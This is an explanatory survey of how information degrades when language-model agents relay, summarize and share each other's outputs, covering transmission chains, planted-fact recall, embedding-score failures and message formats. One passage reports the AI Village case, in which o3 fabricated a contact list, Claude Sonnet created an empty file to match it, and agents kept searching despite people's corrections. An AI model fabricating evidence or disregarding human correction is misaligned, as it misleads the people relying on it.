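# Measuring how shared knowledge degrades when language-model agents relay and summarize each other's outputs

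## What it means for shared knowledge to degrade between agents

Developers now connect language models so that one model works from text that another wrote. One model may search a set of documents, another may condense the findings, and a third may draft a decision from the condensed version. Information can disappear or change along the way. To measure this, researchers compare what the models received at the start with what a reader can still learn from their later outputs.

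In an invented example, a town council commissions a review of its drinking water, and the review produces this brief: "Lead exceeded the legal limit in 14 of the 120 homes tested, all of them built before 1970. Corroded pipes may be the cause. Four of the five reviewers recommend replacing the pipes; the fifth suspects the treatment plant and wants it tested first."

Three models relay the brief in turn, each told to pass on the important points briefly. The first writes: "Lead exceeded the legal limit in 14 of 120 homes tested. Corroded pipes may be the cause. Four of five reviewers recommend replacing them; one wants the treatment plant tested first." The second writes: "About 10% of homes tested had too much lead. Corroded pipes may be the cause, and most reviewers recommend replacing them." The third writes: "About 10% of the town's homes have too much lead because of corroded pipes.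 Reviewers recommend replacing them."

The models dropped the age of the homes at the start. They rounded 14 of 120, nearly 12%, to "about 10%" and presented it as a share of the whole town rather than of the tested homes, which were all old. They changed "may be the cause" to "because of". They reduced the fifth reviewer to the word "most", then left the reviewer out entirely. Every model followed its instruction, but a council that reads only the last version has no reason to test the treatment plant.

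An *agent* here is a language model that receives text, acts on an instruction and produces output that others may use. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, reserve the word for models that plan, act and observe the result in a loop. Experiments on relayed text often use a single call to a model, with no loop or memory. The *source* is the text or set of facts that the agents receive at the start, and a *handoff*, or hop, is one transfer of text from an agent to the next. Agents in sequence form a *chain*, in which each sees only what the previous one wrote. In a *network*, some agents receive the outputs of several others.

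Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, write a chain as a series of texts s₀, s₁, …, s_N, in which a model T produces each text from the one before it under a fixed instruction C:

sₜ₊₁ ~ T(sₜ | C)

The sign ~ means that the model draws its next text at random from a range of possible texts, so two runs from the same source can end differently. Only the text is passed along the chain. In chains of Gemini 3.0 Flash, an average of 8.8 of 26 details survived 100 handoffs.

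The method comes from psychology. Frederic Bartlett introduced it in 1932 as "serial reproduction" to study the combined effect of changes that many different people make (*Experiments on Remembering*, Cambridge University Press, 1995). It was later called the transmission chain method (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008, *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*). Gordon Allport and Leo Postman described a picture to one volunteer in about twenty details and had the account passed along a line of six or seven people. Although everyone was told to be as accurate as possible, about 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, with the steepest loss at the start (1945 paper, reprinted in Schramm, 1960, *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*). Rumors outside the laboratory may behave differently. Schachter and Burdick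 (1955, *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*) planted one and found no distortion.

### Four kinds of decay

*Error accumulation* is the simplest kind of degradation. An agent drops or alters a fact, the next agent accepts the result as valid input, and later agents add their own mistakes. Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure and trace it to an initial error by a single agent. They cite Barrak's study of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence, in which a flawed plan was the largest predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

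Despite the similar name, an *information cascade* is a different process, in which agents follow earlier decisions regardless of their own evidence. The three relays above could not produce one, because they had no evidence of their own. Suppose instead that five agents each hold a different laboratory result and vote in turn on replacing the pipes. The first two vote yes on their evidence, and the other three then vote yes whatever their results show. The decision may still be right, but the five votes reflect only two laboratory results. Reid and colleagues describe a wider failure, "false consensus", which also covers agents that share a base model and so make the same mistake without copying each other. They cite work by Kim and others on more than 350 models, in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

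*Loss of diversity* is a fall in the range of claims that a group holds, as when the suspicion about the treatment plant disappeared. Repeated processing does not always reduce diversity. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), models repeatedly paraphrased or translated their own output, and the variety of distinct sentences could rise or fall, depending on the input and the model.

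*Drift* is a cumulative change in meaning, certainty or framing over many handoffs. The lost "may" is a small example. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that wording moved further toward certainty after five rewrites than after one. The kinds of degradation overlap. The missing fifth reviewer is both a lost fact and a loss of diversity, and which of these a researcher records depends on the measure.

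### Why checks on single agents and final answers fall short

The natural precaution is to test each agent separately. One trouble with this is arithmetic. An agent that keeps 95% of the facts in its input looks reliable, but twenty such agents in a row would leave about 36% of the source if each lost facts independently at that rate. (Chains of people and of models tend to lose most at the start and then level off, so the sum is an illustration and no forecast.)

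Checking each output against its immediate input also uses the wrong reference. In *HawkesLLM* (2026), which simulated text spreading among agents, the average drift was 0.185 from the text each agent had just worked from and 0.450 from the text that started the run. Comparing only neighboring texts would have shown small changes at each step and missed most of the drift from the starting text.

Agents can be perfectly accurate and still lose information the group needs. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe a case in which one agent sees the type of connector a customer ordered and another sees the type the warehouse delivered. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it sees. The two estimates together therefore don't show whether the connectors match, whereas the two types would. In a fuller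 version with 60 test cases, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44, while forwarding the underlying specifications gave it in all 60. Two of the three models, both from the Qwen3.5 family, had reported exactly correct probabilities, so their shortfall came entirely from having to report probabilities instead of specifications. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that the factual accuracy of individual agents cannot adequately explain how unreliable a group becomes.

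Testing only the final answer has a different weakness, because an answer draws on just part of what the agents have written down. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split medical cases and disaster reports among several agents, gave one agent misleading evidence and put false facts into the information all the agents shared. They scored whether the agents answered a multiple-choice question correctly, how reliable their final shared record was, and whether the group could identify the agent with the misleading evidence. Averaged over 21 combinations of model and setting, the answers scored 64.7%, the records 43.1% and the identification of the misled agent 14.3%. On one set of medical cases, GPT-5 answered 86.2% of the questions correctly, but its records scored 33.2%.

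Those percentages are not directly comparable, because an agent can guess a multiple-choice answer correctly. A fairer comparison takes each score relative to its value when the complete, reliable record is available. By that measure, dividing the evidence among GPT-4o agents cut the record score by 34% but the answer score by only 7% to 12% on medical cases where all the evidence was reliable.

Wan and colleagues also found that answers often stayed correct because they did not rely on the false facts in the record. False facts appeared in 14% to 19% of the explanations for correct decisions, against 61% to 72% for wrong ones. The researchers then took 100 medical cases in which the answer was right although false facts remained in the record, and had a model write a broader clinical plan from each record. Forty-three of the plans conflicted with plans based on the correct information. Two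 plans written from the same correct record would also sometimes differ, so the false facts may not explain all 43 conflicts. *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (2026) notes that even when a final check catches an error, it may not reveal when the failure began or which agent contributed to it.

Shared knowledge sometimes degrades without any identifiable error. Reid and colleagues describe "shared-understanding drift", in which agents in a common environment keep adapting to one another until their vocabulary, conventions and treatment of shared files no longer match the facts or the original task. They write that it has "neither a seed error nor a decision point". For example, agents handling a town's water complaints might label a home "affected" if the lead in its water exceeds the limit. Over some weeks, they might extend the label to homes awaiting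 a second test, then to homes on the same pipe. Each extension has a sensible reason, and the next agent adopts it as the convention. The number of "affected" homes could triple without any increase in lead, and someone who read the whole log would struggle to identify any one step as the mistake.

Reid and colleagues' main illustration doesn't fit their definition cleanly. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, though people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. As Reid and colleagues acknowledge, this drift began with a fabrication. Their definition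 better fits the other route they describe, where agents gradually reinterpret a task among themselves. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026) also distinguishes drift from the failure of a component.

Reid and colleagues think one condition behind such drift is that no agent checks the system's output against the user's overall task. To detect the drift, a researcher therefore needs a fixed reference outside the conversation.

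### Three meanings of "ground truth"

That fixed point is usually called "ground truth", a term that conflates three questions: whether the output is faithful to the source, whether it is true of the world, and whether the group still holds the range of claims it began with.

Whether shared knowledge has degraded can depend on whether we measure faithfulness, accuracy or diversity. Suppose the laboratory had miscounted, and 30 homes rather than 14 exceeded the limit. An agent that repeats "14 of 120" is faithful to its source but wrong, and replacing that figure with the corrected one would make its report more accurate but less faithful. Similarly, if later tests clear the treatment plant, a group that dropped the fifth reviewer's suspicion has become less diverse but more accurate.

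Researchers test faithfulness by *planting facts*, which means writing known facts into the source and checking whether a reader can still recover them from later output. *Fact recoverability* is the share of planted facts that a reader can recover. A high value is not evidence that the facts were true.

Evaluators test whether claims are true by checking them against a *reference corpus*, a fixed set of documents that the agents cannot access. The result depends on what the documents cover, because a true claim that appears nowhere in them counts as unsupported.

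A diversity measure such as *Hill-Shannon diversity* can measure the range of a group's claims. It is the exponential of the claims' entropy (roughly, their unpredictability), which equals the number of equally common claims that would have the same entropy. A false claim can raise this number as much as a true one.

### The data processing inequality

Faithfulness along a chain has a mathematical ceiling, the data processing inequality. In words, processing a text cannot add information about whatever the text came from. Let S be the source, A the output of one agent and B the output of the next, which sees only A. Then S → A → B is a Markov chain: for anyone who has A, the source gives no further help in predicting B. The inequality is

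I(S; B) ≤ I(S; A)

where I(S; A), the *mutual information* between S and A, is the average amount by which reading A reduces uncertainty about S.

The proof takes a few lines. A and B together contain exactly as much about S as A does, because the second agent worked from A alone. But what the pair contains is also what B contains plus whatever A would add for a reader who already has B. So

I(S; A) = I(S; B) + I(S; A | B)

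and the last term cannot be negative. That term is the loss at the handoff, and it is zero only if B preserves everything that A contained about S. In the water example, an agent that sees only "about 10%" cannot work back to 14 of 120.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, extend the point from information to errors. The lowest error rate achievable from a set of messages is never below the lowest achievable from the full context they were written from, because a reader with the full context could always write the same messages and then do what their recipient would do. This holds for an ideal reader, but real models use long or noisy texts imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela accept that well-structured messages may then work better than the full text, even though they contain no more information. A grader may therefore recover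 more facts from a late, tidy summary than from an earlier, cluttered one without violating the inequality. *PACE* (2026) adds that groups of agents can also get around the limit when a task requires outside tools or separate contexts.

The inequality no longer applies once a later agent has another route to the source. An agent that can reopen the original brief can restore "14 of 120", because its output then depends on S directly. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies for their report, found that tightly limited customer-facing systems often pass on the full original context when one agent delegates to another, which gives the later agent such a route.

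A later model may also recover a lost fact from its training data. If a brief about a real city loses the mayor's name, for example, the model may fill it in, and a test would then count the fact as preserved even though the chain had dropped it. Using an invented brief, such as the article about library renovations that Ghafouri and Ferrara used, largely prevents this, at least until the brief is published and could enter the training data of newer models.

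## Planting known facts and testing whether they can be recovered along a chain

A researcher can test faithfulness by turning a list of planted facts into a short brief and passing it along a chain of agents that all follow the same instruction. A grader (a program, a model or a person) then checks the message at each hop against the original list. Scoring every hop takes more work than scoring only the last message, but facts often disappear early and unevenly, which a final score doesn't show.

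### Inventing the facts

Real facts make a poor test because an agent or a grader may already know them. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers gave Claude 2,000 facts about pharmacology, compressed them into a summary of about 3,000 characters and asked about 20 chosen at random. Claude answered 40% correctly and reported the rest as missing. If that rate held for all 2,000, the summary would have preserved 800 facts in fewer than four characters each. Even allowing for the small sample, some of the right answers probably came from something other than the summary, such as patterns among the facts or the model's training.

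Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, used templates to produce briefs of twelve atomic facts each. A template is a sentence with gaps that a program fills from lists of invented names and numbers, and an atomic fact is a short statement that a grader can check on its own. A brief about a software migration names the job's owner, a reviewer and an on-call contact. It also gives a deadline, a budget and some technical settings, and says what has to move first and what nobody may do. Other briefs cover incident response and logistics. The program keeps the values it used as the answer key and confirms that the wording of all twelve facts appears in the finished brief.

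No language model helps write the brief or the key, so a model's mistakes can't enter the key. The method also scales. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes the "Book of Veyra", an invented universe of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures, which a program generates from templates and random tables. The program uses a fixed random seed, so anyone can regenerate the same book. It can also print the book in four formats with identical names and numbers, so a researcher can change the format of a source without changing its content.

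No planted fact should be inferable from the others. In the library article that Ghafouri and Ferrara used, 62% of residents support the renovation, 27% oppose it and 11% are undecided. These figures add up to 100%, so a grader who sees two of them can calculate the third and might count it as recovered even though the text no longer contains it.

Templated briefs are dense, as Zeng acknowledges, and nearly every phrase is something the next agent needs. Ordinary reports also contain background, quotations and asides, which an agent might reasonably leave out. High recall on a dense brief may therefore be a poor predictor of recall on a newspaper article.

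### Searching for the words and asking the questions

*String recall* is the share of facts whose original wording still appears in a message. A program can compute it almost instantly and without any judgment, after standardizing capitalization and number formats. But it counts a paraphrase as a loss. In the earlier water example, the source read "14 of the 120 homes" and the first agent wrote "14 of 120 homes". A search for the original phrase would fail, even though both phrases mean the same thing.

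A text search can also find a matching word or number whose meaning has changed. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had Llama 3.1 8B translate a news item into Thai and back 100 times. In the original, a lorry driver faced a fine because a load of slabs had wrecked a car worth £50,000. In the final version, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for colliding with a rock. A search for "50,000" would still find a match.

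*Question recall* is the share of fixed questions that a grader answers correctly from the message alone. In Zeng's experiment, the grader was a language model that received one message and twelve questions, one for each fact. It did not have the original brief or the answer key, and it was instructed to answer "UNKNOWN" if the message did not contain the answer. A program then compared its answers with the key under strict rules; for example, 17 did not match 170.

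Researchers can often tell whether a model has rephrased facts or scrambled them by comparing question recall with string recall. When a strong model relayed the briefs, question recall after six hops was 8.3 points higher than string recall for one compact format, because the model had reworded facts without losing them. When a weak model relayed them, question recall fell 3 to 5 points below string recall for three of the five formats. Zeng takes this as a sign that the weak model kept names and numbers but garbled the relations between them.

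Question recall has weaknesses too. A grader can guess a yes-or-no answer, and it can infer a fact that the message no longer states, as with the three percentages. It should also record missing answers separately from wrong ones, because the next reader of a brief can ask for a missing budget but has no reason to question a wrong one. In *Facts as First Class Objects*, Claude gave no wrong answers and reported every missing fact as missing, although with only 20 questions, the true rate of wrong answers could still be around 15%.

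### Why similarity scores miss lost facts

Several studies of chains instead compare each message with the whole source. Older scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words or phrases that two texts share, and they penalize rewording even more broadly than string recall does. When Mohamed and colleagues had models rephrase news articles repeatedly, the overlap scores dropped quickly, while a score based on checking individual claims declined more steadily.

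Newer scores use an *embedding model*, which converts a text into a long list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar content should receive similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The score tolerates paraphrase better than a word count does. Its weakness is that a very small change in wording can reverse a text's meaning and barely move the vector. "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" scored 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 on the three embedding models in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025).

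Software developers rely on this score to catch such changes. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a check in a working agent system that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarms. One rewrite, which scored 0.9608, changed an order to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into an order to administer it. Changing the threshold would not have helped much, because the altered versions scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, while 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993. In one test set, every rewrite that weakened "must" to "should" scored higher than every faithful rewrite.

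Changing one word can reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase changes most of the words. Embeddings do carry some information about meaning. Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, using only ten pairs per condition, and the two best configurations ranked the paraphrase closer about 79% to 90% of the time. But agents in a chain reword constantly, so a researcher can't hold the number of shared words fixed, and an embedding similarity score will mostly reflect how much the agents reworded.

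Embedding models handle numbers especially poorly, which is a problem for a test built on planted quantities. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" together with two answers that differed only in the figure, 20% or 5%. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), similarity between numbers followed their written form more closely than their size in 19 of 24 models.

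The embedding model in *Focus On Facts* (November 2026) was trained to ignore style and respond to facts, and it does give a lower score when a text omits some. But two texts that share many names can still score high when one garbles how the names relate, and the paper describes the result as "not a calibrated factuality score". For now, embedding similarity can show whether a chain has stayed on topic and help choose which hops to inspect, but it can't replace a count of facts.

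### Five message formats over six hops

Zeng used question recall to test whether the format of a message affects what survives. Agents wrote in five formats, the first of which was free prose. The second, called "precise prose" below, was prose with an added instruction to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. The third was JSON, a common format for storing data under labels, with six fixed labels such as "people", "quantities" and "prohibitions". The last two were triples, which are lines of subject, relation and object, and key-value lines, which give each fact its own label.

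Each agent had to reissue the complete brief in the same format. Zeng ran 100 briefs through DeepSeek-v4-flash in June 2026, and 50 through Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 2024 model with 1.5 billion parameters that fits on a home computer's graphics card. DeepSeek graded both sets, so Qwen's lower scores cannot be due to a weaker grader.

DeepSeek kept almost all the facts, with question recall of at least 0.973 in every format after six hops. In precise prose, all twelve facts survived in all 100 briefs. Key-value lines did worst, losing about 2.7% of the facts at the first hop and practically none afterward. Only free prose kept losing facts, by 0.4 points over the chain. Precise prose was also about a quarter shorter than JSON, at 143 tokens (the word fragments that models process) against 194. A partial repeat with another strong model, mimo-v2.5-pro, showed the same pattern in string recall.

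Zeng also tested whether extra work at each hop would affect recall. DeepSeek had to explain which item was most urgent before passing the brief on, and the explanation was removed before the next agent saw it. The messages grew by 24% to 53%, but recall at the last hop changed by less than half a point in every format. This is little evidence about weaker models, because DeepSeek had so much spare capacity that a modest burden might not affect its recall, and Zeng did not repeat the test with Qwen.

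Format affected Qwen much more than DeepSeek. After six hops, Qwen's question recall ranged from 0.612 for triples to 0.817 for precise prose, a spread of 20.5 points, compared with 2.3 for DeepSeek. 99% of Qwen's JSON messages were valid, so the cause was lost content rather than broken files.

To explain the differences, Zeng separates the loss at the first hop from the loss that follows. If R₁ and R₆ are question recall after the first and sixth hops, then

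1 − R₆ = (1 − R₁) + (R₁ − R₆)

The first part on the right is the *encoding loss*, the facts lost when an agent first converts the brief into the required format. The second part, which Zeng calls drift, is the facts lost as agents copy messages already in that format. Precise prose lost 3.8 points in encoding and 14.5 afterward. JSON instead lost 20 points in encoding and only 4.7 over the next five hops. The table shows all five formats under the weak relay.

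| Format | String recall, hop 1 | String recall, hop 6 | Question recall lost between hops 1 and 6 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise prose | 0.947 | 0.815 | 14.5 |
| Free prose | 0.873 | 0.707 | 21.8 |
| JSON | 0.842 | 0.800 | 4.7 |
| Triples | 0.830 | 0.645 | 20.7 |
| Key-value lines | 0.725 | 0.593 | 14.2 |

By question recall, JSON ranked fourth of the five formats after one hop and second after six. By string recall, it rose only from third to second, because triples started slightly behind it on that measure. Sorting a paragraph into labeled fields is hard for a small model, and it drops facts in the process. But once the facts are in fields, the next agent can copy them more easily because each has a fixed position.

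Two results count against the idea that JSON was stable after the first hop only because it had already lost its fragile facts. Key-value lines started about as low as JSON but then lost three times as much. And of the facts that were correct after the first hop, 94% were still correct after the sixth in JSON, compared with 74% to 85% in the other formats. Zeng can't tell whether this stability comes from the fixed labels, the nested layout, or the amount of JSON that models see in training. JSON also preserves mistakes, since most of the wrong names that Zeng planted partway along a chain survived to the end.

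The encoding losses may be somewhat overstated. Zeng never had the grader answer the questions from the original brief, so some of the apparent loss at the first hop could come from the grader having trouble reading a format. This effect is probably small. The grader scored at least 0.973 on DeepSeek's messages in every format, and string recall, which needs no grader, is also much lower for JSON and key-value lines than for precise prose at the first hop.

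Which format would preserve more facts on a longer chain is uncertain. After six hops, precise prose was 6.3 points ahead of JSON, a lead within the margin of error. If both formats kept losing facts at their average rates, JSON would overtake prose at about the ninth or tenth hop. Zeng labels this an extrapolation, and longer chains give good reason to distrust any forecast that assumes a steady rate.

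### A hundred hops of "the important parts"

Ghafouri and Ferrara passed their 195-word library article through 100 hops of Gemini 3.0 Flash and repeated the chain 100 times. They marked 26 details of 12 types, including names, dates, sums of money, quotations and hedges. Every agent received the same instruction, to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent".

On average, 8.8 details survived, or 34% of the total. The chains lost about two-thirds of the details within the first 20 hops, and the number then stayed around nine for the remaining 80. The text also shrank to about 50 words. It began with one marked detail for every 7.5 words and ended with one for every 5.7, so the agents were cutting material without adding filler.

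At the end of the chain, the text's cosine similarity to the original article was still about 0.78, more than twice the share of the article that had been preserved. The score stayed high largely because the final text was still about a library renovation in Riverside.

Some types of detail lasted far longer than others. Ghafouri and Ferrara summarize this with each type's *half-life*, the hop at which its chance of survival has fallen to 50%.

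| Type of detail | Surviving after 100 hops | Half-life (hops) |
|---|---|---|
| Place, organization, money, quantities | 50% or more | Over 100 |
| People's names, dates, vote count | 25% to 50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, durations, quotations, claims, hedges | Under 25% | 1 to 3 |

Hedges and claims had the shortest half-lives, at one hop each, while the place name survived in every run. The effect of a fact's type is hard to separate from the effect of its importance, because the article contains only one place, one organization and one sum of money, and all three are central to the story. The place name may therefore have survived because it was important, not because models favor places over percentages.

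A follow-up with human readers suggests that a fact's importance to the story matters at least as much as its type. Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people to read either the original article or the version from the end of a chain, and asked them four factual questions. Accuracy was 81% for readers of the original and 42% for readers of the final version. Among the latter, 88% knew what share of residents supported the project, even though percentages were among the types of fact lost fastest. Only 2% knew how many jobs it would create, even though quantities were among the most durable types. The level of support is part of the headline, while the jobs are a side benefit. Templates could separate the effects of importance and type by making the same kind of fact central in some briefs and incidental in others.

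(The 81% is also a useful warning. People who had just read the complete article still missed about a fifth of the answers, so a reader's errors after a relay are not all the chain's doing.)

At the end of each chain, Ghafouri and Ferrara tried to recover the missing details by telling the model to share the information with a human reader. The average rose only from 8.7 to 8.8. This is unsurprising given the data processing inequality, since the model had only the 50-word text to work from. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) applies the same reasoning to *compaction*, in which an agent replaces its history with a summary. Each new summary starts from the last one, so it can lose more information but can't recover what earlier summaries dropped.

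Systems that avoid such losses keep the original available or leave earlier text unchanged. In *ConCise* (2026), an agent adds each new conclusion to its notes and never rewrites the old ones. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a program reinserted ten planted facts into a coding agent's context after each of 138 compactions, using about 240 tokens each time. Tests of these systems don't measure how much information the chain can preserve on its own.

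### Why the two experiments disagree

Zeng's strong relay preserved nearly everything for six hops, while half of the hedges in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains were lost after one. The most likely explanation is that the agents were given different instructions. Zeng asked for the complete brief, so dropping any fact was a failure, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts, so an agent could leave out the number of jobs and still follow its instructions. Zeng's experiment therefore mainly measures how well a model copies, and Ghafouri and Ferrara's mainly measures what a model leaves out when it is allowed to omit details.

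Other work supports this reading. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an experiment by Liu and others in which 15 agents passed on a message with instructions to convey it "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the messages drifted from the source significantly faster. Their drift did not differ significantly from that of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, though the difference was close to the usual threshold. The experiment scored messages by cosine similarity, so it measured how far the text moved but not how many facts were lost. Mohamed and colleagues, who checked individual claims, tried three translation prompts with Llama and found that the stricter ones preserved more of the original facts.

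The two experiments differed in more than the instruction. They also used different models, very different texts, and different temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Ghafouri and Ferrara used a temperature of 1, and Zeng used 0.7. In the translation chains of Mohamed and colleagues, factual accuracy held steady after the first two rounds when the temperature was close to zero, but kept falling when it was 1. Running each experiment's texts under the other's instruction would show how much of the gap the instruction explains, but neither study did this.

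Recall also depends on how much an agent has to shorten the text. Zeng's agents had no reason to shorten anything. Ghafouri and Ferrara's agents reduced their article to about a quarter of its length over 100 hops, and the pharmacology summary was 36.7 times shorter than its source after a single step. Reports of recall scores should therefore include the instruction given to the agents and the change in length.

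Agents can retain information well when they summarize for their own use. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), models analyzing data rewrote their working memory after every step. On one set of tasks, after each rewrite, most of them still had 92% to 100% of the values they had computed. The models included GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which are newer than most of those in the relay experiments. They also had a task to finish, which gave them a clear idea of what they would need later, whereas an agent told only to pass on "the important parts" has to guess what the next reader will want.

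### Why a single loss rate misleads

It is natural to summarize a chain by its loss per hop. Suppose that a chain keeps the same share r of its facts at every hop, so that r^h remain after h hops. For the library article, 34% remained after 100 hops, which gives

r = 0.34^(1/100) ≈ 0.9893

or a loss of about 1.1% per hop. At hop 20 this rate predicts that 0.9893²⁰ ≈ 81% of the details remain, or 21 of the 26. The real chains had about nine. The same rate implies a half-life of 64 hops for the article as a whole, although more than half of the details had disappeared before hop 20.

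Estimating the rate from the early hops errs in the opposite direction. Losing two-thirds of the details in 20 hops means losing about 5.3% of the remaining details per hop. At that rate, only 0.4% of the original details, or a tenth of one detail, would be left by hop 100, but the chains still had almost nine.

One reason is that the facts do not share a rate. If fact i has its own chance rᵢ of surviving each hop, the expected share of n facts that remain is

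S(h) = (r₁^h + r₂^h + … + rₙ^h) / n

If a chain starts with 26 facts, of which nine never disappear and 17 have a half-life of two hops, it loses 19% of its facts at the first hop, about 2% of the remainder at the tenth and almost none at the twentieth. The loss rate falls because the fragile facts disappear early, not because any individual fact becomes safer.

The facts may also be more likely to survive as the text gets shorter, because a 50-word message needs less cutting than a 195-word article. Ghafouri and Ferrara found some support for this in a separate study, where weak arguments survived better alone than alongside stronger ones. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher could send a fragile fact alone in a short message. If the fact still disappeared within one or two hops, text length would not explain the loss.

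*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that losses will speed up rather than slow down when an agent repeatedly summarizes its memory and also uses that memory to decide what to look up next, because a mistake in one summary affects what goes into the next. The library chains could not show this effect because nothing new entered them. A loss rate from one kind of system is therefore a poor guide to the other.

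The better summary is a *survival curve* for each type of fact. For type k it plots

Sₖ(h) = (facts of type k that a grader can recover after hop h) / (facts of type k in the source)

with the counts added up over all runs. The curve should begin at hop 0, with the grader answering from the untouched source, so that later scores have a fair starting point. A second line for wrong answers would show whether facts are vanishing or changing. Half-lives are a convenient supplement, but they omit where the curve ends. Two types of fact could both lose half their number in two hops, after which one might level off at 24% and the other drop to zero.

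A fact that is lost at one step of the chain and recovered at a later one should be checked. In a simple chain, the likely causes are a lucky guess or a grading error.

The margin of error depends on what the researcher repeated. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran one article 100 times, so their margins reflect the model's randomness but not how results would vary across articles. Zeng ran each of 100 briefs once per format, which mixes variation between briefs with the model's randomness. Running many briefs several times each would let a researcher estimate both separately. The calculation should treat each brief as one unit, because an agent that cuts a sentence loses all the facts in it together, and counting those losses as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

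## Tracking facts that are spread over a network of agents

Agents in a network often start with different facts, whereas in a chain all the facts start in one place and travel along one route. One agent in a network may drop a fact that another still repeats, so whether the fact has survived depends on whether we look for it anywhere in the group, only with the agent that first held it, or only with the agent that makes the decision.

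Suppose four agents divide up the water brief, and only one receives the fifth reviewer's suspicion about the treatment plant. If that agent repeats the suspicion in every message, but none of those messages reach the agent drafting the decision, the fact has survived in the group and with its first holder, yet the draft won't reflect it. If the first holder instead tells the drafting agent once and never mentions the suspicion again, the fact is missing from the first holder's later output, but that loss doesn't harm the decision.

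These cases need separate scores. Let F be the set of all source facts, Bᵢ the facts that agent i starts with, and Oᵢ the source facts that a grader can recover from agent i's latest output. Let D be the source facts recoverable from everything the deciding agent receives. With vertical bars for the number of facts in a set,

group retention = |O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_N| / |F|

holder retention = the average over all agents of |Bᵢ ∩ Oᵢ| / |Bᵢ|

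decider coverage = |D| / |F|

Group retention is the easiest of the three measures to score well on, because a single mention by any agent is enough. If six agents each independently have a 20% chance of repeating a fact, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. With two agents, it is 36%. A larger group can therefore score higher even if its members are no better at retaining facts.

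### Hidden profiles

Dividing facts among the members of a group is a method from social psychology. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design, now called a *hidden profile*, in 1985. All members share facts that favor a wrong option, and each also holds private facts that together favor the right one, so the group can find the right answer only if its members pool what they know. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) cites a review of 65 studies of human groups. In those studies, groups discussed shared facts much more than private ones, and they were far less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had complete information.

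Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents choose between three places of refuge. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has well-stocked hotels and that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has blocked the truck. Together, the first two facts rule out the bridge and the last two count against the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, reachable by its driveway.

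Counting facts can mislead in a task like this because some facts matter only in combination. A group that mentions the river and the dam has kept half of the private facts, and together they give it a reason to avoid the bridge. A group that mentions the river and the truck has also kept half but has no reason to avoid either route. A researcher should therefore mark these combinations before scoring.

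On three of these tasks, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% afterward, compared with 73.3% when every agent had all the facts. Human groups improved from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts. Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups with divided facts averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%.

These accuracy scores show that groups failed to use their facts, but not where the facts were lost. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the loss happened during discussion or during compression. They first scripted the discussions so that every agent stated all its facts. Any loss then had to happen when a program compressed the discussion into a short memory for the deciding agent. A memory that stored claims in the order of their first mention kept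 86% of the shared facts but only 26% of the private ones. In unscripted discussions, the deciding agent did worse with the complete transcript than with no notes. Because that transcript included everything the agents said, Imel and colleagues conclude that the useful evidence was missing before compression began.

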